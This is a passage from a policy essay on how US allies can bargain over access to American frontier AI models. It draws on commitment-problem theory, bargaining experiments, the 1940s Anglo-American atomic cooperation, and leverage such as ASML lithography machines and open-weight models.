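Woodward and Rogoyski think the companies that supply the models make assurances less credible, since they have legal obligations to shareholders and creditors as well as to their home government. But the companies earn a growing share of their revenue abroad and have good commercial reasons to keep foreign customers. An ally's businesses can also sign contracts with them that a court will enforce.

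Those protections failed when Washington issued its export-control directive in June. The order covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). The company suspended the two models for everyone because it could not quickly sort its users by nationality. The models were unavailable for 18 days (Rasser 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*). Customers in allied countries generally had no claim under their contracts, because the company was obeying the law. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight.

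The order may not have been hold-up. The legal scholar Théodore Christakis argues in *The Anthropic episode* that it may have reflected a real security concern and was not a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe or any other ally. Reports traced the order to a way around the models' safeguards, and American customers lost access too, which would make little sense if the aim was to put pressure on foreigners. The order is therefore poor evidence that Washington wants to exploit its allies. Because foreign users could not be separated from American ones, cutting off the allies also hurt American businesses, which gave the allies some accidental protection. That protection was already weakening on 26 June, when a further letter exempted selected partners from the licence requirement for one of the models.

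## Do people and states behave as the theory predicts?

The theory assumes that a declining ally can work out what the leader will be able to take once it is stronger, and that the ally may turn down a decent offer today because it expects worse ones later. Real people may be too trusting or short-sighted to do this, or may care more about fairness. Researchers have tested the theory with students and survey respondents, and against the historical record of war. Most results point in the predicted direction, but the effects in the laboratory are much smaller than the simple models imply.

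### A game with 20 tokens

In *Preventive Wars*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) studied the problem through a game played by 470 students in Nanjing. Each round had two stages, with 10 tokens to divide in each. A rising player proposed a division, and a declining player either accepted it or fought. The winner of a fight took all 20 tokens, but fighting cost each player 5 and cancelled any earlier division. The declining player had an 80% chance of winning a fight in the first stage and a 30% chance in the second.

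By fighting at once, the declining player could expect an average of 0.8 × 20 − 5 = 11 tokens. The rising player could give at most 10 in the first stage, and had no reason to add anything in the second, when the declining player could expect only 1 token from a fight. Declining players who cared only about their average winnings should therefore have fought in the first stage of every round. Declining players actually fought then in 56.6% of rounds. Some may have preferred a certain 10 tokens to a gamble worth 11 on average, and 10 out of 20 may also have seemed fair.

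When Abbink and colleagues cut the declining player's early chance of winning from 80% to 70%, a fight was worth only 9 tokens to that player, which the rising player could match. The theory predicted that fighting would disappear, but declining players still fought in 41.0% of rounds. The smaller shift in power reduced conflict by about 16 percentage points, compared with the 100 the theory predicted.

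In the most direct test of the commitment problem, the declining player's chance of winning still fell from 80% to 30%, but the computer enforced whatever the rising player had promised for the second stage. Early fights fell from 56.6% of rounds to 44.3%. The odds and costs were the same in both versions, so the difference comes from the ability to make a binding promise.

Binding promises might have prevented more fights if rising players had promised more. In 42% of rounds they offered less than 11 tokens in total, and declining players fought in 59.8% of those rounds, compared with 31.8% when the offer was 11 or more. Rising players also earned no more when they could make binding promises (3.6 tokens a round, compared with 3.7 when they couldn't), while declining players' earnings rose from 10.2 to 11.8. An AI leader that expected its allies to get most of the benefit might see little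 reason to make binding promises.

In the basic game, rising players could also announce a nonbinding plan for the second stage. These announcements had no detectable effect on whether declining players fought, as the theory predicts for promises that nobody can enforce. Rising players who reached the second stage offered only about half a token on average. These low offers were not always exploitative, because more than half of all first-stage offers were for the full 10 tokens, and a player who gave away the first 10 and kept the second 10 had split the total evenly.

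Abbink and colleagues then varied the basic game in four other ways.

| Version of the game | Cost of fighting, in tokens | Prediction | Rounds with a first-stage fight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic game | 5 | Fight | 56.6% |
| Smaller power shift | 5 | Peace | 41.0% |
| Binding promises | 5 | Peace | 44.3% |
| Two minutes of chat before each round | 5 | Fight | 28.9% |
| Same partner and roles for 20 rounds | 5 | Fight | 37.4% |
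| Expensive fighting | 9 | Peace | 26.8% |
| Cheap fighting | 1 | Fight | 71.8% |

Two minutes of typed conversation roughly halved the number of fights, though it didn't change the players' incentives. Players often used it to agree on an equal split, in which the declining player got either 10 tokens in the first stage and none in the second, or 5 in each. A declining player who takes 5 in the first stage is relying on the rising player to hand over the other 5 later. Declining players rejected a first offer of 5 about 66% of the time without conversation and 31% of the time with it.

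Other experiments have had mixed results on whether agreements that nobody enforces reduce conflict. In *Commitment Problems in Conflict Resolution*, Kimbrough, Rubin and colleagues (2013) let players settle a dispute with a coin toss that the loser was free to ignore. According to Abbink and colleagues, the coin toss could still reduce conflict, while in a separate experiment side payments did so only when they were binding.

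How much fighting destroys may matter more for allies than any other variation, because their alternatives to a deal destroy much less than a war would. In the laboratory, players fought most when fighting destroyed little, and generous offers did little to prevent it. Even declining players who received all 10 tokens in the first stage fought 65% of the time. When fighting destroyed a lot, they fought only 8% of the time after the same offer, and in later rounds fighting almost disappeared.

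### When a longer future makes conflict worse

People who expect to meet again usually cooperate more, since each can punish the other for cheating. But if power is about to shift permanently, a longer future should make cooperation less likely, because the declining side will spend more of it in the weaker position. Tingley's *The Dark Side of the Future* tested this prediction with 72 students.

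In each period, a rising player offered a declining player a share of a prize worth 1. If the declining player refused, each lost 0.2 and the computer held a lottery, whose winner took the whole prize in that period and every later one. The rising player's chance of winning the lottery rose from 30% in the first period to 70% in the second and stayed there. After each period, the game had a 30% chance of continuing for half of the students and a 70% chance for the other half. According to the model, rising players could avoid the lottery by offering 0.73 in the first period if the chance of continuing was 30%, but no offer would be enough if it was 70%.

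The students played against every other person in their session once, then played them all again in a second cycle. In that cycle, they rejected 63% of first-period offers in the long game and 51% in the short one, a difference that could plausibly be due to chance. The difference was much clearer for offers of at least 0.7, which players of the short game should mostly have accepted. Students rejected 61% of these offers in the long game and 35% in the short one.

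Experience seems to have mattered. In the first cycle, the overall rejection rates were almost the same, at 54% and 55%. Tingley also had students in a game theory class play the long game before or after a lecture on repeated games. Those who had heard the lecture were about 9 percentage points more likely to reject an average offer, although the margin of error was wide enough to include no effect. Governments have advisers who can explain the logic, but they can't practice bargaining during a shift in power caused by AI.

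What happened to the declining player after each round probably explains why Tingley's result differs from the one from Nanjing, where students who kept the same partner for 20 rounds fought less. In Nanjing, every new round restored that player's 80% chance of winning, so a rising player who had been greedy in one round could suffer for it in the next. In Tingley's game, the declining player never recovered. An alliance resembles the Nanjing game as long as each ally regularly has something new that Washington needs. If an American lead in AI were permanent, Tingley's game would be the better guide, and the prospect of decades of future dealings would reassure allies less.

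Repetition did not always help, even in Nanjing. Pairs that fought in one round were about 37 percentage points more likely to fight in the next.

### Would Americans take advantage?

The theory also assumes that the rising side will use its new strength. The students in Nanjing had little reason not to, since they were playing against strangers for money. Citizens may think differently about what their country should do. In *Rising Power on the Mind*, Tingley asked American adults about this in two online surveys during the winter of 2013–2014.

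In one survey, 1,372 people read about a fictional island that the United States shared with another country. The other country would become either slightly or much more powerful, and was now asking for a small piece of the American territory. Respondents could accept, or refuse and start a conflict. They were significantly more likely to refuse when they expected the other country to become much more powerful, as the theory predicts. But if the scenario added that both countries would publicly agree to the new division, the size of the coming shift no longer made a clear difference.

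In the other survey, the United States was the country that had grown stronger. The 1,388 respondents chose whether it should demand more of a territory it had divided with another country when it was weaker. Support was highest when the United States had become much more powerful and had never publicly agreed to the division, but even then most respondents did not want to demand more. Respondents also read that many Americans were unhappy with the existing border. When Tingley left that sentence out in a separate experiment, support for demanding more land disappeared.

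Respondents also explained their choices in their own words, and Tingley used software to sort the answers by theme. When the United States was about to decline, the most common theme was that it should act while it was still stronger. Many people instead wrote about the cost of war, or suggested diplomacy or selling the island. So the logic of a commitment problem occurs to many people without prompting, but others see the situation differently.

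These results are mildly encouraging for America's allies. Public promises seem to matter more between countries than anonymous ones do between students, perhaps because people think a country should keep its word. But Tingley's respondents faced no consequences for their answers, and they were ordinary citizens, whom a president may ignore. The wrong in the story was also easy to recognise, whereas an American who would object to seizing a neighbour's land may never notice that a Korean bank is getting new AI models two months late.

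### The record of wars

In some of the best-known historical evidence, the political scientist Graham Allison examined 16 cases since the late Middle Ages in which a rising power challenged a ruling one, and found that 12 ended in war. His count cannot show how dangerous a rising power usually is, because it covers famous rivalries and leaves out states that grew stronger without being seen as challengers. It also cannot separate the fear of future weakness from the rivals' other reasons to fight.

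A better test needs many pairs of states, including uneventful ones, and some measure of what their leaders expected. Historical data show how strong each state was, but the theory is about how strong its rivals expected it to become. Bell and Johnson (2015), in *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War*, built a statistical model to forecast each state's power and used it to estimate the state's future chance of winning a war against a given opponent. When that estimated chance rose, the opponent became more likely to start a war against the state.

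This is better evidence about states than any laboratory game, because real governments made the decisions and bore the consequences. But a forecast made decades later may differ from what leaders believed at the time. Economic and military growth is also not randomly assigned, so a fast-growing state may have been provoking its neighbours in ways that a statistical model does not capture.

War data show whether peace held but not what concessions kept it, and this gap matters even more for allies. A declining state that gave up a little more each year to a stronger neighbour looks the same in the data as one that never had a dispute. The theory predicts this kind of gradual loss without war for allies with poor alternatives, so a study of wars could neither confirm nor refute that prediction.

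Large power shifts are also hard to find. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, call large and rapid shifts in economic power "exceedingly rare". Military shifts can be faster, but states may avoid the most dangerous ones. *When do power shifts lead to war* models a state deciding whether to make a large military investment. If its rivals can see the investment, they would attack before it takes effect, so the state does not invest and peace holds. War becomes possible only when the investment might stay hidden. The historical record may therefore contain few large, visible shifts because the threat of war prevented them. American spending on AI is visible, but no ally will attack the United States to stop it, so past restraint of this kind is weak evidence of how far an AI leader will go.

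*Preventive war and sovereign debt* (2022) reports evidence, from pairs of major powers between 1816 and 1992, that higher interest rates on government debt made war more likely. This finding is harder to explain without the theory, because higher rates also make a war harder to pay for. The theory's explanation is that they make it harder to fund a peaceful settlement, since, as Powell noted, a state that can borrow can offer more at the start. The same paper concludes, from its model, that an unlikely but extreme shift in power is more dangerous than a likely but modest one. If this applies to allies, they may have reason to act even if they think superintelligence is improbable.

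Long civil wars provide indirect support for the theory. Powell reports that a quarter of civil wars last ten years or more, and a tenth last more than twenty-five. Secrets about each side's strength and determination could explain why such a war begins. But after several years each side knows these things fairly well, so a commitment problem is a likelier reason for them to keep fighting. Still, Powell calls the emphasis on commitment problems a research "bet", based on limited evidence that they explain long conflicts better than secrets do.

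### Politicians who expect to lose

American legislatures provide evidence from a situation closer to an ally's, since nobody involved is going to fight. Earlier scholars had argued that politicians protect their programmes because elections are uncertain. In *Electoral Competition, Political Uncertainty and Policy Insulation*, de Figueiredo objected that this argument ignores how much parties differ in their chances of winning. In his model, the pressure to entrench programmes falls mainly on the party that rarely wins.

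De Figueiredo's findings on line-item vetoes and agency procedures fit this prediction, and they come from politicians' real decisions about public money and law. But the findings could also have other explanations. For example, fiscal conservatives who are too weak to cut a budget in the legislature might want the governor to have a veto so that spending falls this year, whatever they expect from later elections. *Strategic Delegation?*, which reports an experiment on American state legislators, notes that political scientists also disagree about how to measure electoral uncertainty and the protection of policies.

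Allies also cannot protect themselves by passing a law, as these politicians did. A weak party that wins one election can bind its stronger rival for years because courts and officials will enforce the law it passes, but Britain or Japan cannot legislate for a future American government. An ally that expects to lose influence has to rely on things it controls, such as its own computing centres, which usually cost more than a change of procedure and may protect it less.

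### How much of this applies to allies and AI?

The evidence supports the expectation that governments facing a large loss of power will become more willing to give things up for protection, and that enforceable promises will make them less willing. It does not support any exact threshold, because people kept the peace in many games where the theory predicted they could not, and fought in many where they had no need to. A government that waited for its allies to reach a calculated breaking point could easily find that they reached it earlier or later than predicted.

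The stakes in the laboratory were small. The students in Nanjing earned about $10 for an hour, and Tingley's earned $17 or $24 on average, depending on the length of the game. Higher stakes could make people calculate more carefully or be more reluctant to gamble. More seriously, none of these tests involves allies. Apart from the cost of fighting, every token one student gained was lost by the other. Japan, by contrast, might become richer and safer because American AI improved, even as Japan's bargaining position got worse. The tests also don't involve a general-purpose technology, which would change a country's hospitals, factories and armed forces at the same time.

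The least tested step is estimating the shift in power, which comes before anyone decides whether to accept an offer. In the experiments, the researchers set the shift and told both players how large it was. Bell and Johnson had to estimate it, but they could draw on a long record of states and wars. There is no comparable record of what a lead in AI allows a country to demand from its friends. Nobody knows how much more the United States could ask of the Netherlands in 2030 than it can today, or how much of the difference Dutch lithography machines would offset. Until somebody can estimate this, an ally cannot determine whether it is facing a shift in power from evidence on how people respond to a known one.

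## Did Britain's early atomic bargain with the United States hold?

Britain and the United States bargained over the atomic bomb, which both expected to transform military power. Britain led the early work but lost its lead within about a year, and in 1943 it made the best deal it could. It got much of what it wanted during the war but little of what it expected afterwards. Close cooperation resumed only in 1958, after Britain had tested its own hydrogen bomb.

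### A lead that lasted about a year

In early 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, calculated that a bomb might need only about a kilogram of a rare form of uranium, rather than the tons others had assumed. By July 1941 a British committee had concluded that a bomb was feasible and might be ready by the end of 1943. Britain then became the first state to decide to build one, according to Brown's *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation*. President Roosevelt's chief science advisers at first wondered whether the work was worth continuing.

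British scientists knew more about atomic weapons than the Americans did, but the war left them few factories or workers. The United States had plenty of industry but no urgent programme. In October 1941 Roosevelt wrote to Churchill suggesting that the two efforts might be "coordinated or even jointly conducted". Churchill took two months to send a cool reply. In *Crucial?*, Lee (2022) counts this among Churchill's more serious errors in dealing with the Americans.

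One reason the British held back was that Churchill's scientific adviser, Lord Cherwell, had warned him that whoever owned a plant for enriching uranium could dictate terms to the rest of the world. However much he trusted his neighbour, Cherwell wrote, "I am very much averse to putting myself completely at his mercy". Cherwell had recognised the commitment problem, but Britain could not build the plant itself, so keeping the Americans at a distance gave it no protection.

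After Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, the American programme grew quickly. British scientists who visited in early 1942 found that it had overtaken theirs. On 30 July 1942 Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge of the British project, told Churchill that Britain's pioneering work was "a dwindling asset". He warned that "unless we capitalise it quickly . . . we shall be outstripped", a line Lee quotes from Margaret Gowing's official history. By then Britain could not find the steel or the skilled workers for even a pilot plant.

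Anderson wanted to merge the two projects while Britain still had something to contribute. Churchill had asked Roosevelt in June 1942 to pool everything on equal terms, and left believing that the president was willing. American scientific and military officials moved policy away from pooling over the rest of the year. In January 1943 they limited British involvement to the few areas where it would help the American project.

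Britain might not have kept an equal partnership even if Churchill had accepted one in 1941. Skinner (2019), in *The Development of Nuclear Military Strategy and Anglo-American Relations, 1939-1958*, argues that the United States sought exclusive control as soon as it became clear that future military power would depend on the bomb. On that view, the delay hurt Britain less than Lee suggests. But with an earlier agreement, British scientists and engineers would have joined the American project a year or two sooner and could have taken more knowledge home.

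### Quebec and Hyde Park

British officials estimated that building a uranium plant without the Americans might cost £50 million, and that the whole effort would need about 20,000 workers and 500,000 tons of steel. The project would probably come too late to affect the war in Europe, so they decided to try Washington again. Churchill asked Roosevelt's aide Harry Hopkins on 27 February 1943 to resume cooperation, and was still asking for a reply on 20 March, according to the US State Department's *List of papers*.

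Roosevelt finally agreed at Quebec in August. In return, Lee writes, Churchill accepted American command of the Normandy landings. The *Quebec Agreement* (Atomic Archive, 1943) bound the two countries never to use the bomb against each other, or against anyone else without the other's consent. A joint committee in Washington would allocate scarce materials. Scientists working on the same problems would share their results fully, but the countries would share information about large plants only where that helped to finish the project quickly. Britain also gave up any commercial benefits beyond those the president considered "fair and just".

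Both sides delivered part of this bargain almost at once. Britain sent some of its best physicists, and the United States let them into Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. The British team there never had more than about 30 scientists, but nearly a third of its long-term members led research groups. The agreement left the commercial benefits for the president to decide later. Its text did not require the Americans to keep sharing information after the war.

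The United States did keep its promise to ask for consent. *Britain and Hiroshima* (Hymans 2009) describes how Churchill approved the use of the bomb against Japan in July 1945, after a brief discussion of what form the approval should take. But the promise was easy to keep because the British government had no objection, and we don't know what the United States would have done if Churchill had refused.

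In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill met at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park and tried to fill the gap left by the Quebec Agreement. They agreed that full military and commercial collaboration should continue after Japan's defeat "unless and until terminated by joint agreement", in the words of Atomic Archive's *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944). The wording gave Britain a veto over any American withdrawal, but the Americans handed over nothing when they signed, and Britain had no way to enforce the promise. When a British representative raised the memorandum in June 1945, two months after Roosevelt's death, American officials could not find their copy. Someone had apparently misfiled it, thinking that "Tube Alloys", the project's code name, referred to naval guns or boiler tubes.

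### What "full and effective cooperation" meant

By the end of the war the United States could make atomic bombs without help, while Britain could not yet make them. In November 1945 President Truman and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada signed a short statement calling for "full and effective cooperation". They soon disagreed about what the phrase meant. Clement Attlee, who had replaced Churchill, argued that Britain had given up its own atomic work during the war and was now entitled to American help with its plants. Truman replied that the phrase covered only basic science and that nobody had told him otherwise, according to Arneson's *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, a State Department memorandum from the early 1950s.

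Truman's reading had some support. On the same day, Anderson had signed a longer memorandum that limited full cooperation to basic research. Britain had accepted vague wording when it had little power to insist on better, and the United States, as the stronger side, then decided how to interpret it.

In August 1946 Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, usually called the McMahon Act. It barred Americans from giving other countries "restricted data", civilian as well as military, and the maximum penalty was death. British scientists still at Los Alamos lost access to documents they had been using freely.

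Britain still controlled uranium that the Americans needed. Most of the available supply came from the Belgian Congo, and from July 1946 the two countries split new supplies equally. Ore piled up in Britain, which had no plants to use it, while the American programme ran short. In November 1947 the United States reopened negotiations. Four of the five American aims that Arneson lists concerned uranium, including the British stockpile and a larger share of the Congo's output.

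The result was the *modus vivendi* of January 1948. It replaced the Quebec Agreement, so Britain lost its veto over American use of the bomb. The United States would get all the Congo's ore for two years, and up to 2,547 tons from the British stockpile if that was not enough. In return, the Americans would share information in nine areas, as far as their law allowed. Arneson acknowledges that they then shared less than Britain wanted.

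Britain thus gave up its best bargaining chip for information that the United States could release or withhold as it pleased. Brown notes that once Washington had the uranium, it had achieved its objectives and had less reason to offer more. Both concessions were smaller than they look, because Britain did not need most of the ore at the time and Congress was determined to end the veto. But the surplus ore was valuable mainly because the Americans were short of it, and Britain sold it without securing much in return.

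### Why did the cooperation end?

Ernest Bevin, the British foreign secretary, told the US ambassador, Douglas, that the British felt the Americans had broken their word (Douglas, 1947, *The Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Douglas) to the Secretary of State*). Douglas answered that the US government had to obey its own legislation. The shift in power is one possible explanation for what happened, but there are four others.

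Secrecy probably made the wartime agreements easier to discard. Congress passed the McMahon Act without knowing about them. Churchill later told the House of Commons that the subject had been too secret to reveal to Parliament, so neither country had ratified the Quebec Agreement (Hansard, 1954). He had not told most of his ministers either. When Anderson proposed in 1944 to inform those responsible for the armed forces, Churchill wrote "I do not agree", according to the British Academy's *The Nuclear Certificate*. If Congress had known, it might have made an exception for Britain. But when a congressional committee learned of the Quebec Agreement in May 1947, its members were furious about the British veto and pressed Truman to get rid of the veto. Openness might also have prevented Roosevelt from signing the agreements.

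In February 1946, while Congress was debating the bill, the public learned of a Soviet spy ring in Canada. The case sent Alan Nunn May, a British physicist who had worked on the wartime project, to prison. Brown notes that the bill's section on the "dissemination" of information soon became one on its "control". Four years later, the exposure of Klaus Fuchs, who had worked in the British team at Los Alamos, ended talks about a joint programme. The scandals help explain why the law was so strict and lasted so long, but not the restrictions of 1942 and 1943, which came before anyone had uncovered these spies.

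Roosevelt had overruled his advisers at Quebec, and when he died and a new president took office, Britain lost the American most committed to sharing. But he had also approved the earlier restrictions in December 1942. Even while Roosevelt was alive, Britain's access had depended on his personal relations with Churchill.

*Atoms, Pounds and Poor Relations*, a thesis on the period, argues that when the war ended, the two governments lost the common interests that had made cooperation possible. The effect of this loss is hard to separate from that of the shift in power after 1945, because both happened at once. But the Americans had already cut the British off in 1942 and 1943, when the two countries were fighting the same enemies.

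If the shift in power was the main cause, we would expect the United States to have kept cooperating only where it still needed Britain, which is close to what happened. In 1943 the Americans let in the particular British physicists they wanted. After the war they kept the joint arrangements for buying uranium but refused to help with British plants, and Attlee complained to Truman about this difference. Skinner likewise dates the American pursuit of a monopoly to well before the McMahon Act.

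During the war, American officials also suspected the British of wanting the research for a profitable post-war industry. Arneson adds that they later hesitated to help build plutonium reactors in a country so exposed to attack, and that they did not want to upset United Nations talks on international control. Britain's plans added to the worry about reactors. According to a US State Department record from 1945, the British ambassador announced a research establishment with its own reactor months before the McMahon Act. The shift in power probably best explains why the United States began to withhold information, while the spy cases and the new law explain why it withheld so much.

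### Did the British bomb or Sputnik restore it?

In January 1947 a small group of British ministers secretly decided to build a bomb. Bevin argued that Britain must not "acquiesce in an American monopoly". Lee thinks the programme had two purposes that seem almost contradictory: to protect Britain if American support failed, and to make Britain a partner worth having again.

Britain tested its first atomic bomb in October 1952, but the Americans tested a far more powerful thermonuclear device a month later. Churchill told the Commons in April 1954 that Britain's work had given it "an independent position" (Hansard, 1954). That August, Congress relaxed the law for countries that had made significant advances in nuclear research, and a limited agreement with Britain followed in 1955. In the summer of 1956, as British bombers came into service, the US Air Force decided to share some of its targeting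 plans. British weapons therefore restored some cooperation before Sputnik, but four years after its first test Britain was still far from full exchange.

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, and Americans felt vulnerable to Soviet missiles. Harold Macmillan, by then prime minister, wrote to President Eisenhower within days to propose pooling their efforts. Eisenhower promised before the end of the month to encourage close collaboration between the two countries' scientists. Britain's hydrogen bomb tests that May and June had given disappointing results, and its first fully successful test came only in November, so that success cannot have caused Eisenhower's promise, although it may have helped the negotiations that followed. The two countries signed the Mutual Defence Agreement in July 1958.

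Sputnik seems to explain the timing of the agreement, and British weapons explain why Britain benefited. Soviet missiles threatened other American allies as well, but none of them got an agreement as broad, including Canada, which had taken part in the atomic project since the war but had no bomb of its own. Skinner also credits both growing international pressure and Britain's progress with hydrogen weapons. When the two countries' weapon designers compared their work later in 1958, the Americans appear to have been surprised by how much the British knew, so Britain had knowledge to offer in return.

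Britain could also offer territory. American bombers had been stationed there since 1948, and in 1957 Washington wanted sites for its Thor missiles. So much changed within a few years that it is impossible to tell from this case how much each change mattered.

### How far does the case apply to AI?

Britain's experience shows that a close ally may withdraw cooperation after an early bargain, even when the alliance survives. One case is not enough to estimate how often this happens, especially a case famous for its breach. The case also cannot show what would have happened if Churchill had accepted Roosevelt's offer in 1941.

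The benefits Britain received during the war lasted better than those the United States promised for afterwards. William Penney, one of the British scientists at Los Alamos, went on to lead the design of Britain's bomb. Congress could close the files to him, but he would still have the knowledge he had gained there. An ally that only rents access to an AI model has less of this protection, because the model stays on the company's computers and the company can switch it off. The ally's engineers would keep their experience of using the model, but they would not know how to build one.

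Private companies develop AI, whereas governments controlled the atomic project and could keep whole agreements secret. Companies that want foreign customers may lobby against a new McMahon Act, but if Congress passed one they would have to obey it, as Anthropic obeyed the export-control directive in June.

AI also changes faster. Britain took almost six years to go from its decision to build an atomic bomb to its first test, and another six to reach the 1958 agreement. Its early bombs were inferior to American ones, but each could still destroy a city. An AI model six years out of date would be of little use against a current one in cyberdefence or financial trading, so an ally may find it harder to regain a partnership by building its own models.

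On the other hand, an ally today has more alternatives than Britain had in 1946. No other country could have sold Britain a working bomb design then, so it had to build its own or go without. Several American companies now sell advanced models, and Chinese developers give away models that are not far behind. The United States also depends on more than one foreign input. But Britain's leverage over uranium weakened as the two countries found new sources of ore, and allies that supply chip-making equipment or memory could lose theirs in the same way if the United States learns to make these products at home.

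## What gives a declining ally bargaining power?

Britain's uranium gave it bargaining power in 1947 because the American programme would have suffered without that uranium. An ally can also gain bargaining power by having alternatives that make it need the leader less. Economists have two main accounts of how alternatives affect a bargain, which differ on whether a poor alternative is worth having.

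### When does an alternative improve the terms?

In the mathematician John Nash's solution, the two sides divide the bargaining surplus evenly, as the carmaker and the parts maker did. If an ally and the leader can produce a total of T together, but would have only A and L without a deal, the ally gets:

(T + A − L) / 2

For example, if the total is 100 and the fallbacks are 20 for the ally and 40 for the leader, the ally gets 40. The ally gains 5 by raising its own fallback by 10, even if it never uses it, or by lowering the leader's fallback by 10. But a threat that would leave both sides 10 worse off gains it nothing, because both fallbacks fall by the same amount.

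The economist Ariel Rubinstein modeled two parties who take turns making offers and lose something with every delay, and his model gives a different answer. Muthoo (2000), in *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory*, explains it with a house that is worth £50,000 to its owner, Aruna, and £70,000 to a buyer, Mohan. If they are equally impatient, they will probably agree on £60,000. Suppose someone else then makes Aruna a firm offer of £59,000. If that offer counted as her fallback in Nash's solution, the price would rise to £64,500. But Mohan can ignore the offer, because he knows Aruna would rather sell to him for £60,000 than to the other buyer for £59,000. If the other buyer offers £65,000, Mohan has to match it, because Aruna would otherwise leave.

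Under what economists call the *outside option principle*, an alternative improves a party's terms only if it beats what the party would get anyway. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An outside option experiment*, tested this principle in the laboratory and found that it predicted the results well in comparison with the conventional use of Nash's solution. But Abreu and Manea, in *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle*, show that when a seller can bargain with either of two buyers, the outcome the principle predicts is only one of many possible. Very patient players could agree on any price from half of what the keener buyer would pay up to all of it, possibly after a wasteful delay.

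Which account fits depends on how the talks might end. Suppose Aruna has no other offer, but house prices may jump on any day. If they do, she will sell to someone else and gain £3,000, and Mohan will buy another house and gain £7,000. An even split of the remaining £10,000 gives a price of £58,000. If Aruna would gain £8,000 after a jump, the agreed price rises to £60,500. Her fallback improves her terms even though she would never choose it, because a jump in prices might end the talks.

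An ally that threatens to leave needs an alternative better than the deal on offer. But an ally may also lose access without any dispute. According to *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), Washington cut off foreign users in June 2026, less than two weeks after Anthropic had extended Mythos to institutions in fifteen partner countries. Because of this risk, even a mediocre fallback is worth something in the negotiation.

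Bargaining power also depends on how well off each side is while the talks continue. Muthoo gives the example of the British government in the 1980s, which built up a year's supply of coal before it faced the miners' union. Brookings suggests that allies jointly stockpile AI chips. Without such a stockpile, delay favours the leader.

For any action an ally might take without the leader's consent, we need to check whether the ally would really take it, how soon it would take effect, what losses it would cause, and whether the leader would believe the threat.

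### Withholding equipment, memory and chips

The Dutch company ASML makes all of the world's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, about 70 a year, and chipmakers use them to make the most advanced chips. If any ally can put pressure on Washington through a supply chain, it should be the Netherlands. In *Challenges to Chokepoints*, Dylan checked this by interviewing former US and Dutch officials about their negotiations between 2022 and 2024. Washington wanted the Dutch to stop selling China some of ASML's older machines, which can also make fairly advanced chips.

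The Dutch probably had less influence than their delay in restricting exports suggests. Washington restricted its own equipment makers in October 2022, which an American official called a "down payment". The Dutch introduced controls only in June 2023 and licensed further shipments after that. ASML shipped 21 of the older machines to China in October 2023 alone. But the two governments had agreed the timetable in advance, and the Dutch revoked licences for the better machines in January 2024, after the Americans complained.

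Washington could have extended its own export law to ASML's machines from the start, because they depend on American technology. The former officials told Dylan that the government held back mainly because the Biden administration valued its alliances. None mentioned fear of Dutch retaliation, and several wished they had pushed harder.

These interviews are the most direct evidence on whether a chokepoint gives an ally leverage, but they cover only one dispute. The Dutch never threatened to cut off supplies that American companies needed, so nobody in Washington had to decide how to respond. The Dutch might also take greater risks to keep access to frontier AI than they took over ASML's Chinese customers. But an administration that cared less about alliances would have had even less reason to show restraint.

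The Netherlands would lose a great deal. A Californian subsidiary of ASML makes the light source for its EUV machines, and the machines depend on chips that American firms designed. Washington could therefore stop ASML from building them, and could also retaliate in finance or defence. Dylan concludes that a chokepoint gives usable leverage only if the leader cannot easily replace the product, would lose more than the ally from a cut-off, and could not break the ally by retaliating. Nash's formula also implies the second condition.

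A halt in ASML's sales of chipmaking machines would take time to hurt, since the machines already in factories would keep working. ASML could do damage faster by withdrawing the engineers who help run them. Either step would also hurt friendly companies, such as Taiwan's TSMC, which makes chips for Nvidia. South Korea could withhold memory and Taiwan could withhold finished chips, probably with quicker effects. But South Korea relies on American protection against North Korea, and Taiwan relies on it against China, so Washington has little reason to expect either to withhold them.

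A government can make a threat more believable by making it harder to back down. Muthoo cites union leaders who stir up their members before wage talks so that the leaders cannot settle for less. An allied parliament could likewise pass a law that would restrict exports if Washington cut off access to AI. If both sides commit themselves in this way, they may end up with no deal.

Carrying out a threat to restrict exports may weaken it in the future. After Japan restricted exports of chip-making chemicals to South Korea in 2019, South Korea developed its own industry, according to Cambridge University's Bennett School (2026). American officials similarly worried that stricter American rules might lead allies to design American parts out of their machines.

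Brookings therefore advises allies not to use their suppliers to apply pressure, and to treat mutual dependence as a reason for restraint on both sides. Winter-Levy and colleagues put more weight on chokepoints, which they consider most valuable if AI advances quickly and the best models stay far ahead of cheap ones. Washington would then have the strongest reasons to restrict access, but its AI companies would also want more chips than ever. The Dutch case supports Brookings more, at least for a country acting alone. Cutting supplies to slow the leader down is a different matter, because the ally would not need to win anything in return.

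### Chinese and other open models

An ally with suitable computers can quickly switch to an *open-weight model*, which anyone can download, and no government can recall the copy. In *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI*, the competition economist Caffarra (2026) points out that these models, many of them Chinese, have come much closer to the best American ones and that companies in Europe and the United States are adopting them. She thinks Europe has been frightened into believing it must pay almost any price for American AI.

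For everyday work such as drafting documents or answering customers, an ally can easily and credibly threaten to switch models, which limits what American companies can charge. The threat is much weaker for cyberdefence, where Kimi K3 did far worse than the best closed models in the British and American test.

Open models may also fall further behind. Their developers improve them partly by training them on the answers of stronger models, which becomes harder if Washington keeps those stronger models from the public. Leicht also worries, in *A Roadmap For AI Middle Powers*, that newer models need a lot of computing power just to run, so an ally that downloads one for free may still lack the chips to use it widely.

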